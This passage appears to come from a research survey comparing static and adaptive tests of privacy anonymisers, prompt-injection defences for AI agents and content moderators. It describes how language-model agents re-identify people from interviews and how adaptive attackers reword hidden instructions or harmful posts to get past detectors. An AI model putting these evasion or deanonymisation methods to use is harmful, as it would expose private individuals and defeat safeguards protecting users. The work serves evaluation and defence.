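Larger models did not generally recover more of the removed values. Ma and colleagues repeated the test with models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and most differences were too small to distinguish from chance. The exception was text with false values, where the 70-billion-parameter model identified 48.5% of the removed values, compared with 59.7% for the 32-billion-parameter model. The larger model sometimes rejected all four options because it treated the false address or name in the text as correct.

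### An anonymiser that practises on a reader

A defender can adapt too. An iterative anonymiser uses a language model to infer a list of personal attributes from a text, rewrites whatever made the inferences possible, and repeats. Krčo and colleagues ran this method with four different lists. The table gives the share of people an attacker could still re-identify, using the three forms of mention described earlier.

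| Attributes on the list | Standard | Non-standard | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 used in the benchmark | 2% | 18% | 18% |
| The same 15 plus ten others | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Five of the 15, chosen at random | 44% | 64% | 22% |
| Presidio's own list | 56% | 84% | 26% |
| No anonymisation | 100% | 98% | 32% |

With the full list of attributes, the method beat all 12 tools in the main comparison on standard mentions. With only five attributes on the list, re-identification rose from 2% to 44%, no better than the average for those tools. It rose because the anonymiser was no longer looking for most of the details that the attacker would use, not because it had become worse at rewriting.

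Even the 2% may be optimistic, because GPT-4.1 anonymised the text, made the guesses that guided the rewriting and judged the result as the attacker. This resembles testing a detector on a rewriter from its own training data. A different reader might detect clues that GPT-4.1 misses.

An organisation that publishes interviews or medical notes can't list every identifying attribute in advance, because almost any unusual detail, such as a rare instrument or the subject of a research project, can identify someone. Adding ten unnecessary attributes to the list did little harm in this test, so a list that is too long seems safer for privacy than one that is too short.

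### Readers that search the web

A reader with a search engine can look up each clue, read the results and search again. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) showed that this takes little skill. Li gave 24 interviews with scientists, taken from a public dataset, to ordinary language models with web search. The models linked six of the interviews to particular published works, which sometimes identified the person interviewed. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents with an older matching method on records of film ratings. When the attacker had the fewest clues, the agents identified 79.2% of people and the older method 56.0%.

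Real interviews rarely come with confirmed identities, so nobody can count the attacker's mistakes exactly. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, solved this by starting from known people. They chose 822 people who had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit, then had a language model use web pages about each person to write an interview with them. Reviewers removed direct identifiers. The five strongest attackers each identified 47% to 48% of the people. Three of the models could identify 15% to 28% without searching, from what they had learned in training.

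The usual defence, masking names of people, places and organisations, did little to prevent identification. In a sample of interviews that attackers had been able to identify, at least one attacker still succeeded on 85.3% after masking. A single attacker would succeed on fewer. The people in the test are also easier to find than most, because their interviews came from public web pages that a search could return.

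Wen and Li's results also suggest that ignoring wrong guesses, as Krčo and colleagues' test does, matters less than it seems. For six of the attackers, between 18% and 45% of all the names they proposed were correct, but 89% to 97% of the names they marked as high-confidence were correct. Someone who acted only on the high-confidence guesses would rarely pick the wrong person.

In another of their tests, telling the models to protect privacy cut average accuracy from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the responses that withheld the name, the model had already retrieved it, so testers need to record what a model finds when it searches as well as what it answers.

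Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, built a defence called AURA for this kind of reader. It works in four steps:

1. A language model with web search reads the interview and adds any unusual identifying details to a standard list of eight attributes.
2. An iterative anonymiser rewrites the interview until a reader can no longer infer the attributes, or until it reaches a limit on the number of rounds.
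3. A program compares the two versions to find which phrases changed, and a language model writes several sets of replacements for those phrases only.
4. The program chooses the set that reveals least, and uses the amount of lost information to break ties.

They tested it on 53 real interviews that an agent had already linked to a particular person or small group. The middle columns count the interviews that each attacker could still identify.

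| Method | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Useful information kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26 | 40 | 27 | 95.6% |
| Iterative anonymiser | 11 | 12 | 10 | 66.3% |
| AURA with eight attributes, using GPT-4.1 | 8 | 14 | 10 | 72.7% |
| AURA with the expanded list, using GPT-4.1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 72.0% |
| AURA with the expanded list, using Qwen3.5-35B | 2 | 7 | 2 | 76.1% |

Expanding the list roughly halved the successes of two attackers and reduced the third's to zero, with almost no loss of useful information. This agrees with Krčo and colleagues' result, and it comes from real interviews and attackers with web search. The last row is the fairest test because a fourth model drew up the expanded list without help from the three attackers. Gemini 3 Flash's zero successes in 53 interviews are still compatible with a true rate of up to about 5.5%.

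### How the choice of reader changes the verdict

GPT-5.4-mini identified 40 of the interviews that Presidio had masked, and GPT-5.1 identified 26. Duong, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface*, tested how much such differences between models matter when testers compare two anonymisation methods. They kept the edited texts fixed and changed the model that tried to infer people's sex, occupation or relationships. Each comparison had one of three verdicts: the first method leaks less, the second leaks less, or the difference is not statistically clear.

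Changing the reader altered 124 of 504 verdicts, but only five switched from one method to the other. In the remaining 119, a difference became clear or stopped being clear. So a tester who uses one reader will rarely pick a method that is clearly worse with another reader, but may well report a difference that would not be clear with another. In one of the five reversals, on court judgments, masking the revealing words leaked slightly more than rewriting them when measured with two models, but slightly less when measured with a third.

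The scoring rule can distort the results more than the choice of reader can. Duong and colleagues' score for each person is the same as the lift in *QuasiLeak-Bench*, except that it counts negative values as zero. Suppose a reader gives each sex a probability of 0.5 before seeing the text, and gives the true one only 0.2 afterwards. The text has changed the reader's belief a great deal in the wrong direction, and the lift is −0.6, but the score is zero, which looks like perfect privacy.

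To test this weakness, Duong and colleagues wrote a program that swaps "he" with "she" and "wife" with "husband" wherever another editor would have masked the word. On medical cases, it misled the reader about the sex of 74% of the people and got the best privacy score of all the methods. When they told the reader about the swap, its average confidence in the true sex rose from 0.252 to 0.769 on the same texts, which shows that the texts still contained the information.

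The false values in Ma and colleagues' test are harder to reverse, because no fixed rule maps a false address back to the real one. But a reader who knows that a tool inserts false values could stop trusting them. A tester should run the attack both with and without that knowledge.

A reader can also answer about the wrong person. In the unedited court judgments, the reader's AUROC for sex was 0.98 for the first person named but 0.32 for everyone else, apparently because it applied the first person's pronouns to the others. The combined AUROC of 0.53 makes the text look well protected, even though it reveals the first person's sex almost perfectly.

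### A guarantee for one declared reader

All these tests report how often particular attackers succeeded. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (Huang, Haffari and colleagues, 2026) adds a statistical guarantee. Its method turns an attacker's guesses about a document into a list of people that contains the right person with a chosen probability, such as 95%. A short list means the document reveals a lot about that person's identity.

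The tester first needs documents whose subjects are known, say 100 of them:

1. The attacker gives every candidate a probability for each document.
2. The tester adds up the probabilities from the most likely candidate down to the true person.
3. The tester sorts the 100 totals and takes the 96th smallest as the cutoff.
4. For a new document, the shortlist contains every candidate whose running total is no higher than the cutoff.

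Suppose the attacker gives four candidates probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. The running totals are 0.5, 0.8, 0.95 and 1. With a cutoff of 0.9, the shortlist contains the first two candidates.

In general, the cutoff is the ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉-th smallest of *n* totals. If *Y* is the true person and *C* the shortlist, the guarantee is

$$\Pr(Y\in C)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha$$

The 95% guarantee holds for any attacker, however accurate its probabilities are, but only if the new document comes from the same kind of source as the 100 earlier ones, so that only chance distinguishes it from them. Huang and colleagues broke this condition by giving the attacker ten blog posts per author when they set the cutoff and only one when they tested it. The shortlist then contained the right author 83.5% of the time instead of 95%. When they set the cutoff on original court judgments and tested it on versions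 with quasi-identifiers removed, the figure was 92.3%.

The guarantee also requires the true person to be among the candidates. If that person is missing with probability *ρ*, the guarantee falls to (1 − *ρ*)(1 − *α*). In one test that considered only the 50 best matches, the true person was missing 16% of the time, and changing the cutoff could not fix this.

The attacker's model, instructions and sources must also stay the same, because the length of the shortlist can depend heavily on what the attacker knows. For court judgments, the typical shortlist contained all 1,268 cases when the attacker had only basic data about each case, but just one case when it had keywords. Removing quasi-identifiers from the judgments lengthened the keyword shortlist to only four cases.

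A long shortlist can also make documents look safer than they are. On a set of biographies, the typical list had 264 names out of 1,000, but the attacker's first guess was right 36.2% of the time. The list has to be long enough to cover the difficult documents too, so its length does not limit how often the attacker gets an easy one right. The 95% is also an average over documents, and the true figure may be lower for people with unusual histories. A tester should report the success rate of the first guess along with the length of the list.

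### When people rewrite a text to protect privacy

Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, studied writers who want to stop a reader from inferring an attribute, rather than evade a detector. They showed 240 people in the United States short comments that each revealed one attribute to a language model, named the attribute, and asked them to rewrite the comment so that a model could no longer infer it. Only 27.6% of the rewrites worked, compared with 50.0% of ChatGPT's when it had the same information.

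The failed rewrites often changed the words but kept the clue. One comment revealed that its author drove a taxi by saying that people respected the author more for "driving them around". A participant changed this to giving people rides, and the model still inferred the job. A participant who changed "MBA" to "my degree" did hide the qualification.

Wang and colleagues looked more closely at 124 rewrites, chosen to include similar numbers of successes and failures. Paraphrasing was the most common approach and worked 37% of the time, while replacing a detail with something more general worked 67% of the time. The choice of sample inflates both figures, so neither is comparable with the 27.6%, but they can still be compared with each other. The gap suggests that paraphrasing suits a writer who wants to get past a detector, because the recipient can usually still learn the fact from the paraphrase.

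These participants made one attempt at each comment and saw no alerts, unlike someone who keeps rewording a message until a detector's warning disappears.

### A proposed test on one group of cues

Each study so far tests only part of that situation. Ma and colleagues try to evade a detector but choose the changes in advance. Wang and colleagues check whether a reader can still infer the fact but give the writer only one attempt. The iterative anonymisers rewrite repeatedly, but in response to a reader, with no detector to evade. None combines rewording, an independent reader and repeated use of the detector's responses.

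Such a test could start from a message in which the detector has found a group of cues, such as the ones that reveal a guest's diabetes. It would then repeat four steps:

1. Reword one or more of the cues without naming the illness.
2. Show the new message to an independent reader who has not seen the original. Ask for a probability for each illness on a fixed list.
3. If the reader can still infer diabetes, submit the message to the detector. Otherwise, discard that version.
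4. Stop if there is no alert. If there is one, use the phrases that the detector marked to decide what to change next.

The figures below are invented. As in *QuasiLeak-Bench*, a blind guess should have a confidence of 0.14, and a version counts as revealing if its lift is at least 0.50.

| Version | Change | Reader's confidence | Lift | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0.80 | 0.77 | Marks all three cues |
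| 1 | The carbohydrate list becomes "nutrition labels on the food" | 0.40 | 0.30 | Not consulted |
| 2 | The list becomes "how much starch and sugar is in each dish" | 0.72 | 0.67 | Marks the fridge and the juice box |
| 3 | The cold fridge becomes "a place to keep my medicine cool" | 0.75 | 0.71 | Marks the medicine and the juice box |
| 4 | The medicine becomes "things that must never get warm", and the juice box becomes "something sweet within reach at night" | 0.62 | 0.56 | No alert |

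The writer succeeds with version 4 after four queries, counting the one for the original message. Version 1 was not a valid rewrite, so it never reached the detector.

The tester can simulate a guest who only wants privacy by submitting every version to the detector, including those the reader could not interpret, and stopping at the first one that raises no alert. The useful figure is then the share of final versions from which the reader can still infer the illness.

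The tester can also use the same records to compare the detector with a reader. For each version with an alert, the tester masks the marked phrases and asks a new reader about the illness. In version 3, the detector marks the medicine and the juice box but not the question about starch and sugar, and that question might be enough for a good guess.

The independent reader should use a different model from the rewriter and the detector, because otherwise all three could overlook the same clue. People should check a random sample of the reader's answers, since automatic judges can disagree badly with human judges. As in other adaptive tests, the tester needs a comparison rewriter that gets the same number of attempts but no feedback. If both rewriters succeed equally often, a static test with several rewrites per message would have given the same result.

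## What a static result shows about an adaptive attacker

A static test gives only partial evidence of how an adaptive attacker would do. If the detector missed even one valid rewrite of a text, an adaptive attacker could use that rewrite too. But even if the detector caught every rewrite in the set, a successful one may exist outside it.

### Upper and lower bounds

A static test tries only some of the valid rewrites that count towards worst-case robustness, *R*. If *T*(*x*) is the set of valid rewrites of text *x* that the tester tried, then

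$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{x'\in T(x_i)}\mathbf{1}[\,s(x')>t\,]\ \ge\ R$$

The left side is the share of texts that the detector caught under every rewrite in the test. It is an upper bound on *R* because trying more rewrites can lower that share but never raise it. A failed adaptive attack also gives only an upper bound, since a lower bound requires a mathematical guarantee.

Suppose a detector catches 170 of 200 target texts under every rewrite in a static set, so its worst-case robustness on these texts is at most 85%. An adaptive attacker then finds valid evasions for 80 of the 200, which lowers the limit to 60%. If 10 of the 30 texts that evaded detection in the static test are not among those 80, then 90 texts have a known evasion and the limit is 55%. Testers should therefore pool the results of all their tests for each text. Even then, the true figure could be anywhere from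 0% to 55%.

Pooling also handles cases where an adaptive attack succeeds less often than a static one. An adaptive attacker could always submit the fixed rewrites first, so a lower adaptive rate means the search was poor or never tried those rewrites. The static result then gives the tighter lower bound on an adaptive attacker's success rate.

### Thirteen defences that had passed

Research on image classifiers shows how loose such an upper bound can be. By 2020, adaptive attacks were the accepted way to evaluate defences against altered images. Tramèr and colleagues took 13 defences from leading conferences, whose developers had tried to evaluate them adaptively, and broke all 13. The developers' attacks had failed because they were too weak.

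No single attack strategy was enough for all 13 defences. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can fully automate an adaptive attack, because someone has to fit it to the defence. Most of the studies below, however, run the same automated attack on every system.

Adaptive attackers also got past most of 12 recent language model defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections more than 90% of the time, although the original tests of most of those defences had found attack success rates near zero.

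### Where a static test is enough

A static test is better than an adaptive attack for checking whether an update has made a detector worse. The developer runs the same saved rewrites on the old and new versions. If the new version misses 12 texts that the old one caught, the developer can read those 12 and look for the cause. An adaptive attack would produce different texts for each version, so a change in its success rate might come from the attack's search rather than the update. The saved set can include successful rewrites from past adaptive attacks, as long as developers do not train the detector on them.

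Static tests also suit ordinary rewording by people who are not trying to evade anything. The average error is then the quantity of interest, not just a lower bound on the error an adaptive attacker could cause. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) applies a static test to guard models, which estimate whether a language model's response is safe. It collects paraphrases of each response, keeps those that a language-model judge confirms as faithful, and checks whether the guard model gives each the same label as the original. This measures consistency, not accuracy, so a guard model that labels a harmful response safe in every wording still passes.

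Some opponents want to evade the detector but cannot test their rewrites on it, for example because they have one attempt and never learn the outcome. A static test can estimate their success rate if its rewrites resemble theirs. The tester also has to be sure that these opponents have no other detector to practise on, since rewrites that evade one detector often evade another.

A bad static result can also make an adaptive test unnecessary. A detector that misses half of a valid static set needs repair, however it would perform against an adaptive attacker.

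### Eleven defences against hidden instructions

AI agents read web pages, emails and files while they work. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in this material so that the agent follows them instead of its user's. In *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026) tested 11 defences against such attacks, including their own detector, CAD.

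The tests used two collections of simulated tasks: AgentDojo, with fairly short tasks, and AgentDyn, with longer ones. The static test inserted a standard attack supplied with both collections. In the adaptive test, the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote each hidden instruction over six rounds and received the defended agent's response each time. An attack counted as successful if the agent did what the attacker wanted. The success rates therefore reflect both the defence and the agent, because the agent may ignore an instruction that the defence let through.

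The table gives attack success rates for eight of the defences when the agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly small model. The last column shows how many AgentDyn tasks the agent completed when nobody attacked it.

| Defence | AgentDojo, static | AgentDojo, adaptive | AgentDyn, static | AgentDyn, adaptive | AgentDyn tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6% | 52.5% | 50.0% | 35.1% | 46.7% |
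| PromptGuard 2 | 56.1% | 49.7% | 48.4% | 35.6% | 36.7% |
| Segment | 53.8% | 22.9% | 45.4% | 32.0% | 28.3% |
| DataFilter | 12.8% | 33.8% | 22.4% | 31.8% | 40.0% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 26.7% | 4.2% | 17.8% | 20.0% |
| ProtectAI | 7.9% | 16.0% | 7.1% | 13.2% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 7.9% | 7.8% | 10.3% | 8.2% | 6.7% |
| DRIFT | 2.5% | 6.1% | 3.4% | 9.9% | 18.3% |
| CAD | 0.0% | 8.0% | 3.5% | 8.6% | 36.7% |

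PIGuard and CAD both stopped every static attack on AgentDojo, but PIGuard let through more than three times as many adaptive attacks as CAD. A buyer who saw only the static results would have had no reason to prefer either.

The gap is small for some defences. Progent's attack success rates on AgentDojo were 7.9% and 7.8%, probably because it restricts what the agent's tools may do, and rewording an instruction does not change those restrictions. DRIFT also works through rules, and its rate rose by only a few points. But with Progent the agent completed just 6.7% of the AgentDyn tasks, down from 46.7% with no defence, and with ProtectAI it completed none. An agent that does very little is hard to attack, so attack success rates should be reported with a measure of usefulness.

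On AgentDojo, the adaptive attack did worse than the static one against six of the 11 defences. Its success rate against Segment was 22.9%, compared with 53.8% for the static attack, apparently because the search did not fall back on the standard attack when its own rewrites failed. The 53.8% remains the better guide to Segment's weakness.

### Training on feature changes and on paraphrases

Adversarial training adds attacked examples, with their correct labels, to a detector's training data. Liu and colleagues compared two ways of producing those examples for CAD. Their results show that a static test can reveal little once a detector passes it.

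CAD judges each sentence of a document separately. Its input has two parts: the embedding of the sentence alone, and the difference that the sentence makes to the embedding of the user's request and the whole document. If *φ* is the embedding model, *q* the request, *d* the document and *d*₋ⱼ the document without sentence *j*, the second part is

$$\phi(q,d)-\phi(q,d_{-j})$$

An instruction to send money stands out more in a restaurant review than in a bill, and the detector can take account of this difference. CAD then deletes the sentences it flags, and the agent reads the rest.

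The first training method changes these numbers directly. It shifts each one by up to a quarter of the average size of such numbers, in the direction that makes the sentence look less malicious to the current detector. The result need not match any sentence that a person could write. The second method uses real text. A language model paraphrased each malicious instruction up to three times in each of seven styles, once and in advance, without any response from the detector. In both cases a weight *α* sets how much the attacked examples count:

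$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attacked}}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{original}}$$

The table gives the results on AgentDojo. "Tasks" is the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack, and "adaptive" is the success rate of the adaptive attack.

| Weight *α* | Feature changes: tasks | Feature changes: adaptive | Paraphrases: tasks | Paraphrases: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
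| 0 (no adversarial training) | 57.6% | 8.0% | 57.6% | 8.0% |
| 0.005 | 57.7% | 6.6% | 57.1% | 6.6% |
| 0.01 | 49.4% | 4.2% | 50.5% | 3.8% |
| 0.05 | 44.0% | 2.1% | 41.7% | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | 44.0% | 1.9% | 24.6% | 0.0% |

The static success rate was 0.0% for every version in the table. A developer who ran only the static test would have seen adversarial training reduce the number of completed tasks without any benefit. The adaptive test shows that a weight of 0.01 roughly halves the attacker's success and lowers the agent's usefulness by seven or eight points. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the agent does, and a developer needs the adaptive results to judge it.

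The two methods performed almost equally well at low weights. Both results are surprising, because the feature changes ignore language and nobody had optimised the paraphrases against the detector. Both methods also helped against an attacker that was not used in training.

The benefit was much less clear on AgentDyn. With a weight of 0.005, the share of tasks completed dropped from 36.7% to about 26%, while the adaptive attack's success rate fell only from 8.6% to just over 8%. With a weight of 0.1 and the version trained on paraphrases, the agent completed no AgentDyn tasks. Liu and colleagues recommend choosing the weight separately for each use, and these figures suggest that for some uses it should be zero.

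### Forty cases chosen for vulnerability

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, tested seven existing defences and a new one, RETA. They ran five families of static attack on 420 AgentDojo cases, but ran six adaptive attacks on only 40 because those need far more resources.

The table shows some of the results for an agent built on the small model Qwen3-4B. "Strongest" means the attack that succeeded most often against that defence.

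| Defence | Static average, 420 cases | Strongest static | Adaptive average, 40 cases | Strongest adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 46.2% | 32.1% | 57.5% |
| Sandwiching | 17.1% | 25.5% | 16.3% | 27.5% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 6.0% | 20.8% | 30.0% |
| MetaSecAlign | 3.5% | 4.5% | 12.5% | 25.0% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 5.7% | 33.8% | 50.0% |
| RETA | 2.9% | 3.3% | 2.9% | 7.5% |

Across the seven existing defences, the strongest attack succeeded on average 21.7% of the time in the static test and 41.8% in the adaptive one. According to He and colleagues, this is evidence that static tests overstate robustness. The conclusion is probably right, but the two percentages come from different sets of cases. To make the adaptive test demanding, the researchers chose 40 cases in which at least one fixed attack had worked on the undefended agent, preferring those in which the agent had also completed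 the user's task. The 420 static cases include many in which no fixed attack had worked.

The strongest static attack beat PIGuard on 24 of 420 cases (5.7%), while the strongest adaptive attack beat it on 20 of 40 (50.0%). Over all 420 cases, the adaptive attack's success rate would have been 4.8%, lower than the static rate, if it had failed on the other 380, and 95.2% if it had succeeded on all of them. The published figures do not narrow this range. Running the static attacks on the same 40 cases and reporting those results separately would have allowed a direct comparison.

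It is fairer to compare results with and without PIGuard within each set. On the 420 static cases, PIGuard cut the average attack success rate from 33.3% to 3.3%. On the 40 adaptive cases, the average was 32.1% without a defence and 33.8% with PIGuard. Both adaptive figures come from the same 40 cases, so the choice of cases cannot explain the lack of improvement. PIGuard protected strongly against the standard attacks, but this test showed no protection against attackers who could revise their text.

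The adaptive attacks also missed known weaknesses. The researchers chose 40 cases and at least one fixed attack had beaten the undefended agent on each, but the strongest adaptive attack beat that agent on only 23. RETA's 7.5% attack success rate (three of the 40 cases) is therefore encouraging but does not establish its worst case. Chance alone leaves a range of about 3% to 20% for this one attack.

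### Training against a narrow attacker

RETA trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action follows from the user's request. Its training examples come from a second model that learns to attack the agent. He et al. first tried a simpler version that rewarded the attacking model only for success, and that model settled on repeating two kinds of message. Training the agent on these messages lowered the success rate of the strongest adaptive attack from 57.5% to 40.0%, but the success rate of one family of static attacks not included in training rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

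They then added a reward for attacks unlike those already collected. The table shows how three versions of the defence performed against static attacks kept out of training and against the strongest adaptive attack.

| Training | Static success | Adaptive success |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks only | 26.0% | 50.0% |
| Varied attacks from the second model | 4.2% | 17.5% |
| Varied attacks, with checks against the user's request | 2.9% | 7.5% |

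The variety of the training examples seems to matter more than whether an adaptive attacker produced them. This would explain why plain paraphrases in seven styles worked for CAD, while the output of a successful but repetitive attacker worked poorly here. But the two studies used different defences and attacks, and neither tested this explanation directly.

The static and adaptive tests ranked these three versions in the same order. The static test was informative here because it used attacks excluded from training, whereas CAD's static score was already zero and could not improve.

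### Posts that had already escaped moderation

*EvoHarmBench* allows a cleaner comparison because its static and adaptive tests start from the same texts. It contains 5,002 posts from Chinese platforms, covering abuse, spam, gambling and fraud, pornography, and advertising that draws users elsewhere. All had got past a platform's moderation before users reported them, so the static test already consists of successful human evasions.

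The researchers sorted the posts into 229 groups with similar content and disguises. For each group, a language model wrote one rewriting strategy and revised it over 12 rounds, using the moderator's decisions and stated reasons. A rewrite counted only if another automatic check found the harmful intent still recognisable. The table shows how often seven large language models, acting as moderators, missed the posts.

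| Moderator | Missed as written | Missed after 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% |

For some groups of posts, moderators with a perfect static score still missed many rewritten posts. In one group, which steered readers to social media contacts, the moderators caught every post as written but missed 94.2% on average once the posts were rewritten.

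People reviewed 272 rewrites that had passed both a moderator and the validity check, and found harmful intent in 83.8%. Multiplying the 80.3% average by 0.838 gives about 67%, still far above the static 38.4%. The check also rejected many rewrites that people considered harmful, so the true figure could be higher.

A further experiment measured how often an attacker could succeed without consulting the target. The researchers took 1,000 final rewrites made against each of three moderators and submitted them to the other two. Between 48.7% and 55.4% succeeded, compared with the three moderators' static miss rates of 31.7% to 37.1%. If an attacker can practise on one moderator but gets only one attempt at another, the static test on the original posts underestimates their success rate, and the full adaptive test overestimates it. A static test on transferred rewrites fits this attacker best.

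The benchmark contains no harmless posts, so a moderator could get a perfect score by blocking everything. Even the scores in the adaptive column are therefore a limited guide to which moderator a platform should use.

### A lead that nearly disappears

In *Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization*, Maljkovic, Briglia and colleagues (2026) tested detectors of requests for harmful images. Their own detector, HyPE, learns only from harmless requests. It places each request in a curved space, fits a boundary around the harmless ones, and flags anything outside it.

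They then ran a program that rewrites a request in another style, using the target detector's predictions to guide its choices. They ran it separately against each detector, at two strengths. The table gives recall, the share of harmful requests caught, on a collection called ViSU.

| Detector | Unaltered | Rewritten, strength 0.4 | Rewritten, strength 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyPE | 98% | 67% | 58% |
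| NSFW-Classifier | 80% | 65% | 57% |
| Latent Guard | 52% | 0% | 0% |
| DiffGuard | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Detoxify | 26% | 0% | 0% |

HyPE still ranked first, but its lead in recall over NSFW-Classifier shrank from 18 points to two and then to one. It remained the better detector mainly because it raised fewer false alarms. About 97% of the rewritten requests and harmless texts it flagged were harmful, compared with 62% to 65% for NSFW-Classifier. Latent Guard went from catching about half of the harmful requests to catching none, and its static score gave no indication that it would fail completely.

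Maljkovic and colleagues also gave an attacker full access to HyPE. A setting controlled how much this attacker valued evasion over staying close to the original request. As the setting rose from 0 to 1, HyPE's recall fell from 99% to 12%. The researchers argue that this does not count against HyPE, because at high settings the requests lost most of their harmful meaning, and so did the images generated from them.

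That objection to the 12% is right, since an invalid rewrite proves no weakness. But it does not establish that HyPE reliably catches any request that keeps its harmful intent. The evidence on meaning consists of example requests and images, with no count of valid evasions at each setting. Recall had already fallen to 80% at 0.3 and 35% at 0.5, and some of those evasions may have been valid. The attack ran for only ten rounds, and a longer search, or one with a better measure of meaning, might find valid evasions that this one missed.

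### Whether the order of detectors survives

Testers often use static results to choose between detectors, and for that only the order has to be right. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree. It is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The published success rates give these values, leaving out the systems with no defence:

| Comparison | Systems ranked | Correlation of static and adaptive order |
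|---|---|---|
| *EvoHarmBench* | 7 | 0.89 |
| Liu and colleagues, AgentDyn | 11 | 0.86 |
| Liu and colleagues, AgentDojo | 11 | 0.68 |
| He and colleagues, agent built on Qwen3-4B | 8 | 0.41 |
| He and colleagues, agent built on Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 0.29 |

Each value is uncertain because there are so few systems. The systems' ranking changed least between the two tests in *EvoHarmBench*, where all seven moderators are large language models given the same instructions and both tests used the same posts. Even there, GPT-5.5's static lead of more than five points over Gemini 3.1 Pro disappeared under attack. The ranking changed most for He and colleagues, who compared very different kinds of defence and used different cases for the two tests.

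Much of the disagreement between the static and adaptive rankings in their results comes from PIGuard, which was second of eight in the static test and last in the adaptive one with both agents. Leaving it out raises the correlation for Qwen3-4B from 0.41 to about 0.86. PIGuard also fell in Liu and colleagues' AgentDojo results, from a tie for first place to seventh. This is a problem for anyone choosing a detector by its static results, because the detector with the most misleading static result was also among the highest ranked.

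One explanation is that a detector can reach the top of a static ranking either by recognising malicious content however the attacker words it, or by recognising the particular wordings in common test sets. A static test built from those wordings cannot distinguish between these. Detectors at the bottom have usually failed at both, and PromptGuard 2 was last in all four of Liu and colleagues' rankings.

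A tester with a limited budget could therefore use static results to drop the clear failures and run the adaptive attack only on the leading candidates, though this can discard a decent system. Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, ranked sixth of eight in He and colleagues' static tests but third in their adaptive ones.

### What a guarantee covers

All the results so far are upper bounds on robustness. Certified robustness provides a lower bound by proving that no change of a stated kind can alter the classifier's answer. *CluCERT* (2025) calculates this guarantee for text as a radius, measured in words or word fragments. If a text has a radius of three, replacing up to three words or fragments cannot change the answer, whatever attack is used. The classifier may also withstand more replacements than the radius guarantees.

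*CluCERT* belongs to a family of methods called randomised smoothing, which classify many randomly altered copies of a text and take a vote. A simple version of the idea hides words at random. Suppose a text has 100 words and each copy shows only ten of them. An attacker who replaces *d* words can affect only the copies that show at least one replaced word. The share of such copies is

$$1-\frac{\binom{100-d}{10}}{\binom{100}{10}}$$

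An attacker who replaces three words can affect about 27% of the copies. If more than 77% of the copies of the original text led to a flag, at least half still will after any three replacements, and the text stays flagged. For six replaced words, the required share rises to about 98%. For seven, the attacker can affect more than half of the copies, so even a unanimous vote can't guarantee that the text stays flagged. In practice the program samples copies instead of trying every combination, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence.

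Paraphrasing is far outside this range, since it changed 96% of word positions in Shill and Nandi's experiments. Showing fewer words in each copy extends the guarantee but gives the classifier less information, and even with one word per copy, the guarantee could cover at most 49 replacements in 100 words. The radius also counts replacements position by position, so it does not cover inserting, deleting or moving words, which paraphrasers routinely do.

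Better methods could enlarge the radius, but the number of changed words would still be a poor measure of meaning. Replacing 96 words can bring a 100-word text within four words of any other text of that length. The result would fall under the guarantees of both texts, so a classifier with a guarantee that wide for every text would have to give all 100-word texts the same label, which would make it useless. Even a narrow guarantee can cover a single replaced word that reverses the meaning and should change the label.

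Liu and colleagues suggest that existing certified defences for numerical inputs might work for CAD, because training on feature changes did. Such a defence could prove that CAD's answer stays the same whenever the embedding changes by less than some amount. It would not prove that every paraphrase of an instruction stays within that limit, and no one has a way to list every paraphrase and check.

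*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) avoids the problem by listing the allowed changes in advance. It certifies decisions that are based on embedding similarity, using two finite lists of edits to a text. One contains edits that preserve the meaning, such as replacing a word with a synonym, and the other contains edits that change it, such as adding a negation or changing a quantity. The embedding passes if every edit on the second list moves it further than any edit on the first. Both lists are needed because an embedding model that gave every text the same numbers would never react to a harmless edit but would also miss every change in meaning. Similarly, a detector that flags every text has perfect worst-case robustness but is useless because it doesn't distinguish between texts.

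The same approach would turn a static test into a limited guarantee. If a tester allows exactly 50 rewrites of a text and the detector catches all 50, the tester knows the detector's exact worst-case robustness for that text over that list. The guarantee doesn't cover rewrites outside the list. Adding more can only weaken it, because the detector may miss the 51st.
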